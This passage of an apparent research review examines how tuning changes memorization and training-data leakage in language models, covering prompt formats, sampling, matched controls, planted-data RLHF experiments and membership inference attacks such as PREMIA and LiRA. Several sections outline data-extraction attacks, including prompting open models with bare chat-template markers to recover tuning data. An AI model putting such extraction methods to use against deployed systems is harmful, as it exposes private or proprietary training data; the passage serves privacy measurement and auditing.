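| Tuned model in its template, with and without the first words of the reply supplied | Start of the reply | The model can continue the text but rarely starts to |
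| Tuned model alone and the product built on it | System prompt, filters and other software | The product suppresses copies that the model would write |

Direct requests are another kind of test, because a base model may not treat them as requests. Instruction-style prompts can reverse the usual ranking, and in *Alpaca against Vicuna* (2024) the tuned models scored higher on memorization than their base model. Using only one type of prompt therefore skews the comparison, since excerpts draw out more leakage from the base model and requests draw out more from the tuned model. The fairest comparison uses the same fixed set of prompts for both versions and reports each prompt type separately, along with the highest leakage found for each version.

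System prompts, the instructions a company places before a conversation, further complicate the comparison because almost any text in that position can affect copying. Satvaty and colleagues did not isolate the effect of system prompts, but they placed retrieved documents before the prefix. Without a retrieved document, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the 32 tokens following the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" a probability of about 1 in 1.7 billion. Adding a document that began with a question about the word for a lover of silence raised the probability to about 1 in 6,700. In another case, a forum post about plotting data cut the probability of some Yellow Pages boilerplate from about 6% to practically zero.

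Longer prefixes make the result more stable. Llama was tested with and without a relevant document, and of the passages extractable in at least one condition, 72% were extractable in both with 32-token prefixes and 91% with 128-token prefixes. A before-and-after test should therefore use both short and long prefixes, and the same system prompt (or none) for both versions of the model.

If a chatbot's copying rate falls after an update, the company may have retrained the model, or it may have added an output filter to the product and left the weights unchanged. Only a test on the model itself can distinguish the two. Even without a filter, a chat model's failure to continue a passage is weak evidence that it hasn't memorized the passage. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that ChatGPT did not reproduce text when prompted naturally, even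 though it had already produced that text under an attack. The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related non-conversational model, to better estimate what the base model had memorized.

### Willingness and recall

Just as copying an excerpt depends on starting and then completing it, a leak in answer to a direct request depends on complying and then getting the words right:

$$\Pr(\text{leak}) = \Pr(\text{comply}) \times \Pr(\text{recall} \mid \text{comply}).$$

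The leakage rate equals the compliance rate times the recall rate among compliant responses. This is exact if "comply" covers every response in which the model tries to supply the text, since no other response can then contain it. Suppose that before tuning a model complies with 20% of requests and reproduces the text in half of those responses, so it leaks 10% of the time. If tuning lowers compliance to 10% and recall stays at one half, it leaks 5% of the time, so leakage has halved with memory unchanged. Someone who finds a way to make the model comply every time would still succeed on about half the attempts, provided that recall is the same on the requests it used to refuse.

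That condition can easily fail, because a model does not refuse at random. Suppose a model receives 500 requests for famous texts, which it recalls 90% of the time when it complies, and 500 for obscure texts, which it recalls 10% of the time. Before tuning, it complies with 100 requests of each kind, so its overall recall is 50%. After tuning, it refuses more often, especially when asked for famous texts, and complies with 20 of those requests and 80 of the others. It now reproduces 18 famous texts and 8 obscure ones in 100 attempts, so its measured recall falls to 26%, even though its recall of each kind of text has not changed. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating recall separately for each kind of text, or by supplying the first words of every reply so that refusals no longer affect which texts they test.

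Recall is also hard to measure when the model rarely complies. If a model complies with 10 of 1,000 requests and reproduces the text in 5 of those, its recall is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%. An interval that wide is consistent with the model having lost most of the memorized text or none of it.

In ordinary use, people don't ask for training text, so the relevant measure is how often it appears anyway. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared this propensity with the prefix test on three base models whose full training data they could search. When the prompts were everyday sentences, 0.4–0.9% of responses contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, 9.0–13.6% did. With no prompt, 41.4% of OLMo 3 32B's responses contained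 such a run, and most of the long matches the researchers inspected were coding exercises and other code. A prefix test on randomly chosen documents therefore neither estimates ordinary leakage nor sets an upper limit on it.

Barmina and colleagues combine the two rates into a score, the rate under ordinary prompts divided by the sum of the ordinary and prefix rates. This score can be misleading in a before-and-after study. If the ordinary rate stays at 1% while the prefix rate falls from 9% to 3%, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.25, although users see no more copied text than before. Barmina and colleagues recommend reporting both rates with the score, and for tuned models the two rates are more useful than the score.

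### Greedy decoding, sampling and exact probabilities

Most research still uses greedy decoding to decide whether a passage is extractable, and so do developers' own reports on new models. It needs one response per passage and gives the same answer each time (apart from small numerical differences). But it cannot distinguish a passage that almost came out from one the model has never seen. A text with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample will appear at least once in 100 samples about 63% of the time:

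$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The same text may score zero on the greedy test. If tuning then cuts the chance of producing it to 0.1% per sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples falls to about 10%, but the greedy score stays at zero. Sharpening can hide a rise in the same way.

Repeated sampling is closer to what a user or an attacker would do. Barmina and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prefix prompt, and 21–36% of the prompts produced a long match at least once, roughly two and a half times the rate per response. But rare matches take many samples to detect or measure. A 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once requires about 300 samples. Reliably estimating a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples for each passage, according to the paper on near-verbatim extraction by Cooper and colleagues.

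For an exact text, researchers who have the weights can skip the sampling and calculate the probability of the continuation, as Cooper and colleagues did for 200 books. They feed the model the prefix and the true continuation together, a technique called teacher forcing, which takes a single pass through the model. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows how to turn the resulting probability $q$ into a number of attempts. The number $n$ needed to extract the text with probability $p$ is

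$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

If each attempt has probability $q = 0.001$ of producing a passage, extracting it at least once with probability $p = 0.95$ takes about 3,000 attempts. A before-and-after study can report that tuning raised the number of attempts needed from, say, 300 to 3,000, which is more informative than reporting an extraction rate of zero for both models.

The sampling rule must be the same for both versions. Many studies use top-$k$ sampling with $k = 40$, which allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Under this rule, a continuation has zero probability if any of its tokens ranks 41st or lower, so a slight change in ranking during tuning could make a passage seem no longer memorized. Scoring with the model's full distribution at temperature 1 avoids this because every text then has a probability above zero.

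Teacher forcing scores the memorized text only as the next thing the model writes, which is a bigger weakness for tuned models. A chat model might begin with "Here is the next passage" and then copy the passage perfectly, but teacher forcing would not count this response as a leak. Satvaty and colleagues prefer probabilities to leak rates because leak rates depend on how someone attacks the model, but their result with the chat template shows that probabilities also depend on the prompt. Researchers need to sample whole responses and search them for the text when they use a chat template, though exact probabilities are better for raw excerpts.

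A search for memorized text can miss matches. Most of the long matches that Barmina and colleagues found after prompting with a document's opening came from other documents, so checking only the expected continuation would have missed them. Exact string matching also misses close copies. *Extracting alignment data in open models* gives an example of a response that scored 0.68 for string similarity with a training example and 0.97 for similarity of meaning. Measuring similarity of meaning can produce false matches, since two solutions to the same arithmetic problem will resemble each other whether or not the model memorized either. For books and articles, a reasonable compromise is to match strings but allow a small number of edits.

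### Matched control text

Tuning might change how well a model guesses text it has not memorized, so comparing raw counts of copied text before and after tuning does not separate memorization from guessing. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn the usual informal check for guessing into a statistical test with a known false positive rate.

The researchers fix the whole procedure before looking at any scores: the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the way of scoring a passage. They then collect $N$ controls, passages that are known to be absent from training but share the source, format and length of the passages under test. Every passage, whether candidate or control, goes through the same procedure and receives a score, such as the probability of its true continuation. For a candidate $s$ and controls $W_1, \dots, W_N$, the conformal p-value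 is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N + 1}.$$

The p-value is the share of all $N+1$ scores, including the candidate's own, that are at least as high as the candidate's. If the model had never seen the candidate, and the researchers had picked it in the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to have any rank. With 5,000 controls, for example, its chance of ranking in the top five would be 5/5001. General predictability is therefore a poor explanation for the score of a candidate with a very small p-value.

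Suppose there are 5,000 controls and the researchers accept a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Multiplying 0.001 by 5,001 gives 5.001, which they round down to 5. The threshold is the fifth-highest control score, and a candidate must score higher than that to pass. If four controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is $(1+4)/5001$, or just under 0.1%, and the candidate passes. If five do, the p-value is $6/5001$, or about 0.12%, and the candidate fails. The smallest possible p-value is $1/5001$, or about 0.02%, so testing at a lower false-positive rate would require more controls.

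Cooper and colleagues applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. With ten-token targets, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the candidates and 1.84% of the controls, so false positives accounted for about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. With 50-token targets, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

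Exact probabilities with a calibrated threshold found more memorized text. For 50-token continuations, the threshold at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was about 0.000009, because the model hardly ever gives a long unseen passage a higher probability. For ten-token continuations, it was 0.95. A 50-token continuation with a one in 50,000 chance of appearing is therefore good evidence of memorization, even though a ten-token one with a 90% chance is not. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the test counted 2.64% of the training passages as memorized at 50 tokens and 1.06% at ten.

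A deliberately flawed experiment shows why controls matter for tuned models in particular. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct 50-token passages and told it to repeat each one exactly. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 training passages, which would look like massive leakage without a control. But it also succeeded with 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after the training cutoff, because it was copying its prompt. Instruction tuning would probably raise both rates, and a study without controls could mistake the improvement for increased memorization.

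A prompt can also supply the answer in less obvious ways. One method searches for a short string of tokens that makes a model produce a target, and counts the target as memorized if the string is shorter than the target. With a slightly relaxed success rule, Cooper and colleagues found such a string for Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take. They also found one for a remark that another athlete made in 2026, long after the model was trained, but that string contained several words from the remark. The method has a second problem in a before-and-after study, because a string optimized on the base model may not work on the tuned one even if the text is just as easy to extract with a different prompt.

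#### Using the test on two models

A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights, and another prompt or decoding rule might bring it out. The test limits false claims of memorization, but not how much memorized text it misses. If 300 passages pass before tuning and 200 pass afterwards, up to 100 fewer are detectable by this procedure, but that is not evidence that the model has forgotten 100 passages.

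Tuning can also move the threshold. If it makes a model better at predicting encyclopedic prose in general, the control scores rise, and a passage whose probability has not changed may drop below the new threshold. Each version of the model therefore needs its own threshold, calculated from the same controls. The raw probabilities of the training passages should be reported alongside the calibrated rates, since the two can change in different directions.

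Cooper and colleagues compared models of different sizes rather than models before and after tuning, but the same design can be used for tuning. They scored the same passages and controls with each OLMo 2 model and set the same false-positive rate for each. That rate cancels when one model's result is subtracted from another's, so only the passages on which the two models disagree affect the difference. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the 13B model had memorized 0.94 percentage points more of the passages than the 7B model, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.27. The difference between the 32B and 13B models was 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.35, so at that false-positive rate one could not tell from the data which had memorized more.

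The controls must be text that neither version was trained on. Among the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, Cooper and colleagues found 12 that contained older text. Removing them raised the estimated memorization rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%, because the highest-scoring controls determine the threshold. Tuning data can also overlap with the controls. Developers often write or collect it after the pretraining cutoff, so a 2024 article can be absent from the base model's training data but present in the tuned model's. Such a control would raise the threshold for the tuned model only, making it seem that tuning had reduced memorization.

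### Confounds that remain

Outsiders do not know what most models trained on, so Barmina and colleagues could use only models with fully public data. They left out tuned models because they would have had to index the tuning data as well to tell whether a match came from pretraining or from tuning. The two sources often overlap, since SFT data can include famous speeches, textbook problems or answers written by another model that has memorized the same text. A passage in both sets has had extra training, so its probability may rise while that of similar passages falls. Researchers can search the tuning data for every test passage and report the overlapping ones separately.

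Even deleting a passage from the training data does not make it a clean control. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers retrained a 1B OLMo 2 model after removing every exact occurrence of 1,000 sequences that the original had memorized. Given 25 tokens of context, the new model still produced the next 25 word for word for a significant fraction of the sequences. Some were presumably guessable, and others may have remained in the data in slightly different versions. Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility of near-duplicates in discussing two earlier studies with similar findings. They argue that a near-duplicate counts as training data, so a model that completes the text may well have memorized it. A model could also guess an email address built from a person's name and employer.

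Further training of any kind can make a model less likely to reproduce data it memorized earlier. Barmina and colleagues compared a 7B base model with a version that had gone through another 30 billion tokens of pretraining, two thirds of it in Danish, but no instruction or preference tuning. On the same prefixes, the share of responses with a long match to the original data fell from 13.6% to 11.4%. To attribute a drop of this size to DPO, a researcher would need a comparison model that received a similar amount of other training.

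The choice of test passages can by itself create a drop in measured leakage. Passages that the base model is known to reproduce give a high starting rate, but the model will have reproduced some of them partly by luck or by a narrow margin, so almost any change to the weights will lower the count. In *Train Once, Answer All*, for example, the original model's extraction rate on the selected sequences peaked at the checkpoint used to select them. A random sample of training passages avoids this problem, though it needs to be larger because most passages are not memorized.

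Choosing a checkpoint after seeing its leakage causes a similar error. If ten checkpoints of a tuned model each have a true leak rate of 1%, and each is measured on 1,000 independent responses, the lowest measured rate will on average be about 0.55%. Developers who reported only that checkpoint would seem to have cut leakage by nearly half, even if the model also leaked 1% of the time before tuning. They can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on the quality of its answers before anyone measures leakage, or by confirming the result on fresh passages.

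Many comparisons also report two percentages without confidence intervals. In a test on 5,000 passages, a rate of 0.74% means the original model reproduced only 37. Suppose the tuned version reproduces 25. If it lost 12 of the original 37 and gained none, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons. If it instead lost 30 and gained 18, the total would still be 25, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. A paired analysis distinguishes these cases, while separate intervals for the two rates would be the same in both.

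Responses to the same prompt are not independent, and neither are neighbouring passages from the same book. Barmina and colleagues account for the first dependence by resampling whole prompts, each with all ten responses, when they calculate their intervals. Treating the ten responses as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

### A specification

A before-and-after experiment that avoids these problems would need the following.

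1. A model with public pretraining and tuning data, and a checkpoint from before and after every tuning stage. Ideally several tuning runs with different random seeds, plus one that receives a similar amount of training without the stage under study. The researchers choose the checkpoints before measuring leakage.

2. A random sample of training passages, including ones that the base model does not reproduce, with continuations of at least 50 tokens. The researchers record how often each passage occurs in the pretraining data and whether it recurs in the tuning data. They analyse pretraining text, SFT examples and preference data separately.

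3. Several thousand matched controls that appear in neither the pretraining nor the tuning data, even as near-duplicates. Where researchers can train the model themselves, they can do better by choosing at random which of two similar documents to include, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did with a coin flip for each pair.

4. The same prompts for both versions: raw excerpts of several lengths, the same excerpts in the chat template, the template with the start of the reply supplied, direct requests, and ordinary questions that do not seek the text. The system prompt stays fixed, and no output filter intervenes. A test of the finished product, with its filters, is a separate experiment.

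5. Exact probabilities from the full distribution on raw excerpts, and repeated samples in the chat formats, with a search for near-verbatim matches anywhere in the response. For direct requests, the researchers label each response as compliant or not, and report compliance and recall for each kind of text. A greedy score is useful mainly for comparison with older studies.

6. A separate threshold for each version and prompt format, set from the same controls at the same false-positive rate. The results give the rate for training passages, the rate for controls, and the threshold.

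7. The number of passages that became extractable and the number that stopped being so, with a paired interval for the difference. The calculation resamples whole documents, so that many passages from one book do not count as independent.

8. A determined attempt with the same budget for both versions, such as 10,000 samples per passage or a short fine-tuning run on unrelated text. The base model needs the fine-tuning as well. Ma and colleagues included this step, and the extra training hardly changed the pretrained Llama's scores.

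## Experiments with known data placed in the tuning pipeline

Much of this specification is easier to meet for tuning data than for pretraining text, because tuning is cheap enough for researchers to run themselves. They can write examples that exist nowhere else, place them in one stage but not another, and check whether the finished model reproduces them. Pappu and colleagues, at Google and Google DeepMind, did this with a code-completion model.

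### The planted programs

A code completion model fills a gap in code using the code before and after it. For this task, Pappu and colleagues used Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that can run on a phone. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, wrote 6,554 short Python programs for tasks such as encrypting a message. The programs rely on an invented code library, so Nano could not have learned them in pretraining.

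In 2,992 of the programs, one line opens a file. The researchers took 1,489 of these and replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths that resemble personal information, such as a medical records folder labelled with someone's full name. Each path appears in about 15 programs. They labelled the altered programs "good" and the other 1,503 "bad", so that a reward model would learn to favour paths with names in them. They deliberately made leakage more likely by rewarding the model for writing the text that should stay private. The remaining 3,562 programs have no such paths. For each of these, the researchers used a random line of code as the text to complete and labelled the program "good".

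To test for memorization, the researchers gave a model the code around the gap, let it write 64 tokens with greedy decoding, and compared the result with the original. They accepted a match at a normalised edit distance of 0.1 or less, meaning that the edits needed to turn one string into the other amount to at most a tenth of the longer string's length. They also looked for the closest match anywhere in the output. In one example, the model reproduced the target line perfectly and then kept writing, so the whole output had a distance of 0.82 from the target, while the best-matching stretch had a distance of 0. Searching for the closest match matters when comparing models before and after RLHF because RLHF tends to make completions longer.

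### Counterfactual memorization

Code is predictable. After an unclosed bracket, almost any model will write the closing one, whether or not it has seen that line before. Pappu and colleagues therefore used a counterfactual definition, which compares two models on the same example. Let $f_1$ be a model trained on a dataset that includes example $x$, and $f_2$ a control model trained on the same dataset without $x$. If $x_p$ is the prompt, $x_t$ the target and $d$ the normalised edit distance, then $f_1$ has counterfactually memorized $x$ when

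$$d\big(f_1(x_p),\, x_t\big) \le 0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad d\big(f_2(x_p),\, x_t\big) > 0.1.$$

Unlike a test with matched control text, this one doesn't require similar unseen passages, which are hard to find for something as varied as code. But taken literally, it requires a separate control model for every example, which is expensive.

For the RLHF experiments on Nano, Pappu and colleagues used a single control, a version of Nano fine-tuned on public code but none of the planted programs. This test is less strict than the definition because the control lacks thousands of related programs as well as the one under test. A model trained on the planted programs can learn the invented library's function names and conventions from the other programs, then guess a line that the control would get wrong. The test would count that guess as memorization. The researchers limited the problem by dropping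 targets that were shorter than ten tokens or closely resembled their prompts, but some matches may still be guesses.

### What survived reinforcement learning

In one experiment, Pappu and colleagues included the planted programs only in supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Nano on the programs for 18 epochs, or passes through the data, and then ran reinforcement learning with prompts and a reward model that did not use them. After fine-tuning, the model had memorized 319 of the programs without file paths. After reinforcement learning, it still had 43% to 47% of those 319 memorized at each of three strengths of the KL penalty. That is less than half, although the paper's abstract says such examples remain memorized "in the majority of cases", a claim repeated in the survey by Xiong and colleagues.

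The abstract fits the file paths better, though only when the KL penalty was fairly strong.

| Model | Completions with a planted path | Single-line infilling score |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 54.8% | 0.507 |
| After RL, KL strength 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.519 |
| After RL, KL strength 0.1 | 46.8% | 0.431 |
| After RL, KL strength 0.005 | 12.6% | 0.217 |

The trend in the middle column agrees with the formula for the KL optimum, in which a weaker penalty lets the model move further from its starting point. But the right-hand column, from a standard test of filling in a missing line, shows that the model with the weakest penalty also lost more than half of its ability to complete code, which makes it too weak to release. A model that is worse at completing lines in general will also reproduce fewer file paths, so the drop to 12.6% is poor evidence that a light KL penalty removes memorized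 text.

Repetition probably explains why the paths survived better than the other programs. Each path occurred in about 15 programs, so over 18 epochs the model trained on it roughly 270 times, compared with 18 times for a line that occurred in one program. The 319 that the researchers chose had all passed the test before reinforcement learning, so their number could only fall. That may be why more than half later failed it even under the strongest penalty, which left both the file paths and the infilling score intact.

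### Reward-model data and prompts

For the next experiment, Pappu and colleagues started again from a language model that had never trained on the planted programs. They put the programs in the reward model's training data and used only the programs' prompts, not the targets, in reinforcement learning. The reward model learned to score good examples clearly higher than bad ones. The language model tuned against it memorized 0.9% of the programs that had no file paths and never produced a planted path. A model fine-tuned directly on the same programs memorized 17.6% and produced planted paths in 50% of completions.

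The researchers then tried to provoke a leak by weakening the KL penalty. The model collapsed and answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. The programs without file paths were all labeled "good", and 40–50% of their lines were comments, so the reward model had probably learned to give comments a high score. The researchers retrained the reward model on only the programs with file paths and tried again, but still found no demonstrable memorization. This result is consistent with the argument that a reward carries little information.

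The gap between 17.6% and 0.9% is harder to interpret. Pappu and colleagues used learning rates of 0.005 to 0.01 for direct fine-tuning and 0.000003 for most of the reinforcement learning, a difference of more than a thousandfold. Learning rates for different algorithms are not directly comparable, but the direct fine-tuning was aggressive enough to damage the model, which had an infilling score of 0.512, compared with 0.708 for the control. The result of direct fine-tuning also varied between runs. In the earlier experiment, a model trained on the same planted programs, mixed with different public code, memorized 319 of them, or about 9%. Less aggressive fine-tuning might have led to even less memorization. The low rate for reward-model data is better supported, because the run that rewarded only file paths lasted 177 epochs and still produced no detectable leakage.

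The model also memorized few of the prompts used in reinforcement learning. In a run where the programs appeared only as prompts, the researchers split each sufficiently long prompt into 50 tokens of context and 50 tokens of target. Fewer than 0.5% counted as memorized after 70 epochs, even with the weakest KL penalty. The settings still matter, since raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the low share memorized after 14 epochs.

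The researchers repeated these experiments with the much larger Gemini Pro as the language model and Nano as the reward model. They also replaced the planted programs with public code and with ordinary chat data. Memorization of prompts rose slightly but stayed below 1%, and few reward-model examples showed signs of memorization.

### Is RLHF safer than direct preference learning?

Pappu and colleagues also trained two open models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on the planted programs with IPO, which needs no reward model.

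| How the programs entered training | Model | Programs without file paths | File paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

They conclude that RLHF is the safer choice for sensitive preference data. The third column strongly supports this, since the rate under IPO is about twenty times the rate under RLHF. The training losses also support it, because IPO's loss applies directly to the response tokens.

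But the comparison changes the model as well as the method. Nobody ran IPO on Nano or RLHF on Gemma, so some of the difference could come from the models. Nano's control had also already been trained on code completion, whereas Gemma's was the plain pretrained model. If IPO taught Gemma to fill gaps in this style of program, it would get some lines right that pretrained Gemma gets wrong, and the test would count them as memorized. An unknown share of the 18.2% could therefore reflect skill at code completion rather than memorization.

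The file paths are the planted text that most resembles personal information, and on them IPO and RLHF are hard to distinguish. IPO reproduced paths for 0.6% of the programs, about nine of 1,489, and RLHF reproduced none. Direct fine-tuning reproduced paths in half of its completions, so IPO's results here are much closer to RLHF's. On the other programs, IPO's results look just like those of fine-tuning.

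One possible reason is that the good examples in the file-path data had a person's name in the path and the bad ones didn't. A model might therefore reach IPO's target gap by favouring names in general, without learning which of the 100 paths belongs in which program. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the risk of a model revealing a customer's details from preference data depends on whether it needs those details to tell good answers from bad.

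So RLHF plausibly leads models to reveal long stretches of memorized text less often than IPO does, but the factor of twenty is not a reliable estimate for other models. For short personal details, the experiment gives almost no reason to prefer one method to the other. It also didn't test DPO, which uses a different loss and could well have a different rate.

### Detecting preference data

Other researchers have compared DPO with PPO by membership inference instead of extraction. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, introduced a test called PREMIA, for an attacker who already has a prompt and two responses and wants to know whether the model trained on them as a preference pair. The attacker divides each response's probability under the tuned model by its probability under a reference model, usually the SFT model from before preference optimization, and subtracts:

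$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

DPO trains a model to widen this kind of gap, so an unusually large gap suggests that the pair was in the training data. The results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen training pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

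| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where votes determined the preferred answer, the attack nearly always recognised pairs used in DPO but rarely did better than chance against PPO. On IMDB film reviews, where the preferred text was the more positive one, it mostly failed against the larger models under either method. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the task. Mistral could tell preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of an epoch. Once a model has learned to favour positive reviews, it does so even in pairs it has never seen, which makes the training pairs hard to tell apart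 from the rest. The planted file paths showed the same pattern, since an easy rule separated good from bad and IPO left almost nothing to extract.

Different learning rates weaken the comparison. Feng and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0005 and PPO at 0.000054, about a tenth of that. Both used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights and usually calls for higher rates, so LoRA doesn't explain the gap. Some of DPO's exposure may come from its training settings. PPO probably didn't escape detection merely because it had barely changed the model, since the PPO version of Mistral got a better average reward than the DPO version (−0.77 against −1.04, from −1.92 for the base model).

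The paper also argues theoretically that DPO should overfit its preference data more than PPO does. Its proof that DPO is at least as exposed as PPO omits the KL penalty and assumes that both methods reach their best possible solution. The argument gives a reason to expect the result, but the measurements are the main evidence for it.

In both PREMIA and the planted-program experiments, training directly on preference pairs left more trace of the data than training through a reward model, but the two measured different kinds of trace. DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response, which makes the response easier to detect but harder to extract. The attack on Mistral identified rejected Stack Exchange answers with an AUROC of 0.76, even though training had made the model less likely to write them. An AUROC of 0.93 for whole pairs therefore does not mean that the model would recite them.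 The attacker must also already have the full text and be able to read exact probabilities from the model. Having the exact reference model matters less, since an OpenLLaMA model of a different size still gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 on Stack Exchange.

Scores above chance can also have other causes. Mistral after SFT alone scored 0.61 on rejected answers, although its SFT data contained only the preferred ones. Training on the same questions may have shifted the probabilities of other answers to them. Differences between the published training and evaluation sets could also raise scores. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a cleaner design for DPO, using a variant of PREMIA that averages log-probabilities over the response. Members are pairs the trainer drew at least once during 100 steps of DPO, and non-members come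 from the pairs left in the same pool.

#### A stronger attack

PREMIA applies one threshold to every pair, although some pairs naturally have larger gaps than others. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, sets a separate standard for each example. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes it, the attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the example and some without it, and fits a bell curve to the scores in each group. The attacker then calculates how much more likely the real model's score is under the curve for models trained with the example than under the curve for models trained without it.

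Suppose a preference pair scores 2 on average in shadow models that trained on it and 0 in those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the pair scores 2 in the real model, the likelihood ratio is $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1 in favour of membership. The attack takes a lot of compute because it requires so many models, and it can be less accurate if the scores do not follow a bell curve.

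*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, published in 2026, adapts this attack to preference data under the name LiRA-J. It reports privacy risks across a range of datasets and model families, and examines how the tuning method and the amount of regularisation affect them. Regularisation, which includes the KL penalty, discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. The broad finding of exposure is consistent with PREMIA, but it doesn't show whether a model will write out a preferred answer, which Pappu and colleagues measured.

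High scores from these attacks also need careful interpretation. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's advantage largely shrinks on well-regularised models, and that its positive predictions become much less reliable when few candidates are in the training data. In the example above, if one candidate pair in 100 was in the training data, a ratio of 7.4 raises a pair's probability of membership from 1% to about 7%. An auditor can still use the attack to rank pairs by how exposed they are, but an outsider testing a long list of candidates would wrongly identify many of them as training data.

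### Recovering tuning data by meaning

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and colleagues started with only the markers of the chat template, whereas membership inference requires the attacker to already have the text. They planted no data and worked with models whose developers had published the tuning sets. They compared the outputs of OLMo 2 13B with its tuning data, focusing on the 939,000 examples used for SFT.

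The result depended largely on the researchers' choice of metric. The usual threshold for near-verbatim copying is a string similarity of 0.9 with a training example, and almost none of the 100,000 outputs reached it. The researchers then used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Using a similarity threshold of 0.95 for these lists, they estimate that string matching had missed at least 90% of the recoverable data.

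Some of those extra matches may not be memorized, because a model that has learned what tuning data looks like will write new examples in the same style. When the prompt contained only an end-of-text marker, the outputs had an average similarity of 0.857 to their nearest training example. With the marker for a user's turn added, the average was 0.892. The template clearly steers the model towards its tuning data, but high scores are common on this scale even without it. A useful control would be to compare the outputs with examples from the same sources that the developers had left out of training. If outputs reached a similarity of at least 0.95 to those examples nearly as often, most of the matches would reflect a learned style.

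The right measure also depends on what one wants to protect. Barbero and colleagues were thinking of companies whose tuning data is a trade secret, and for them similarity of meaning is the right measure. They trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, which another model had filtered, and compared it with the official SFT version. Their model did slightly better on school mathematics (78% against 74%) and much worse on following precise instructions (50% against 66%). A competitor could get a good part of the dataset's value this way. For personal information, similarity of meaning is nearly useless, because two customer records that differ only in the phone number have almost the same meaning, yet the phone number is the only part that could harm anyone.

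Pappu and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of reinforcement learning prompts were memorized, which seems to conflict with an experiment by Barbero and colleagues. They drew 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model tuned with PPO on mathematics problems, and found some training questions word for word, including one on dividing polynomials. The likelihood of many training questions also rose after tuning, in some cases from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

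These probabilities help reconcile the two findings. A question with probability $10^{-11}$ would turn up about once in 100 billion outputs. At $10^{-5}$, it would turn up about once in 100,000, the number the researchers drew. Tuning can therefore make a question a million times more likely and still leave it very rare. Pappu and colleagues measured the share of all prompts that greedy decoding would complete, which can stay tiny even when a large sample contains some verbatim questions. The kind of data also differs. Mathematics problems circulate widely online, so Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model may have seen some of them in pretraining, whereas the planted programs were new.

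Barbero and colleagues say they do not know what causes the rise. Part of the rise could come from a general shift towards writing mathematics questions, which would also make questions the model never trained on more likely. Without figures for such questions, the size of the memorization effect is uncertain. The verbatim copies are still good evidence that a tuned model can reproduce RL prompts, whichever stage of training it learned them in.

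The attack works only where a user controls the template, as with open models. A commercial chatbot adds the markers itself, so a user cannot easily send a marker on its own. The OLMo 2 experiment concentrated on SFT examples, so it provides little evidence about the 378,000 preference pairs used in the same model's DPO stage.

### What private DPO protects

One response to the detectable traces DPO leaves is to train in a way that limits them. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical privacy guarantee that covers only one part of the preference data, the person's choice between the two responses. On a political or medical question, that choice can reveal an opinion or a condition. The method treats the prompt and both responses as public.

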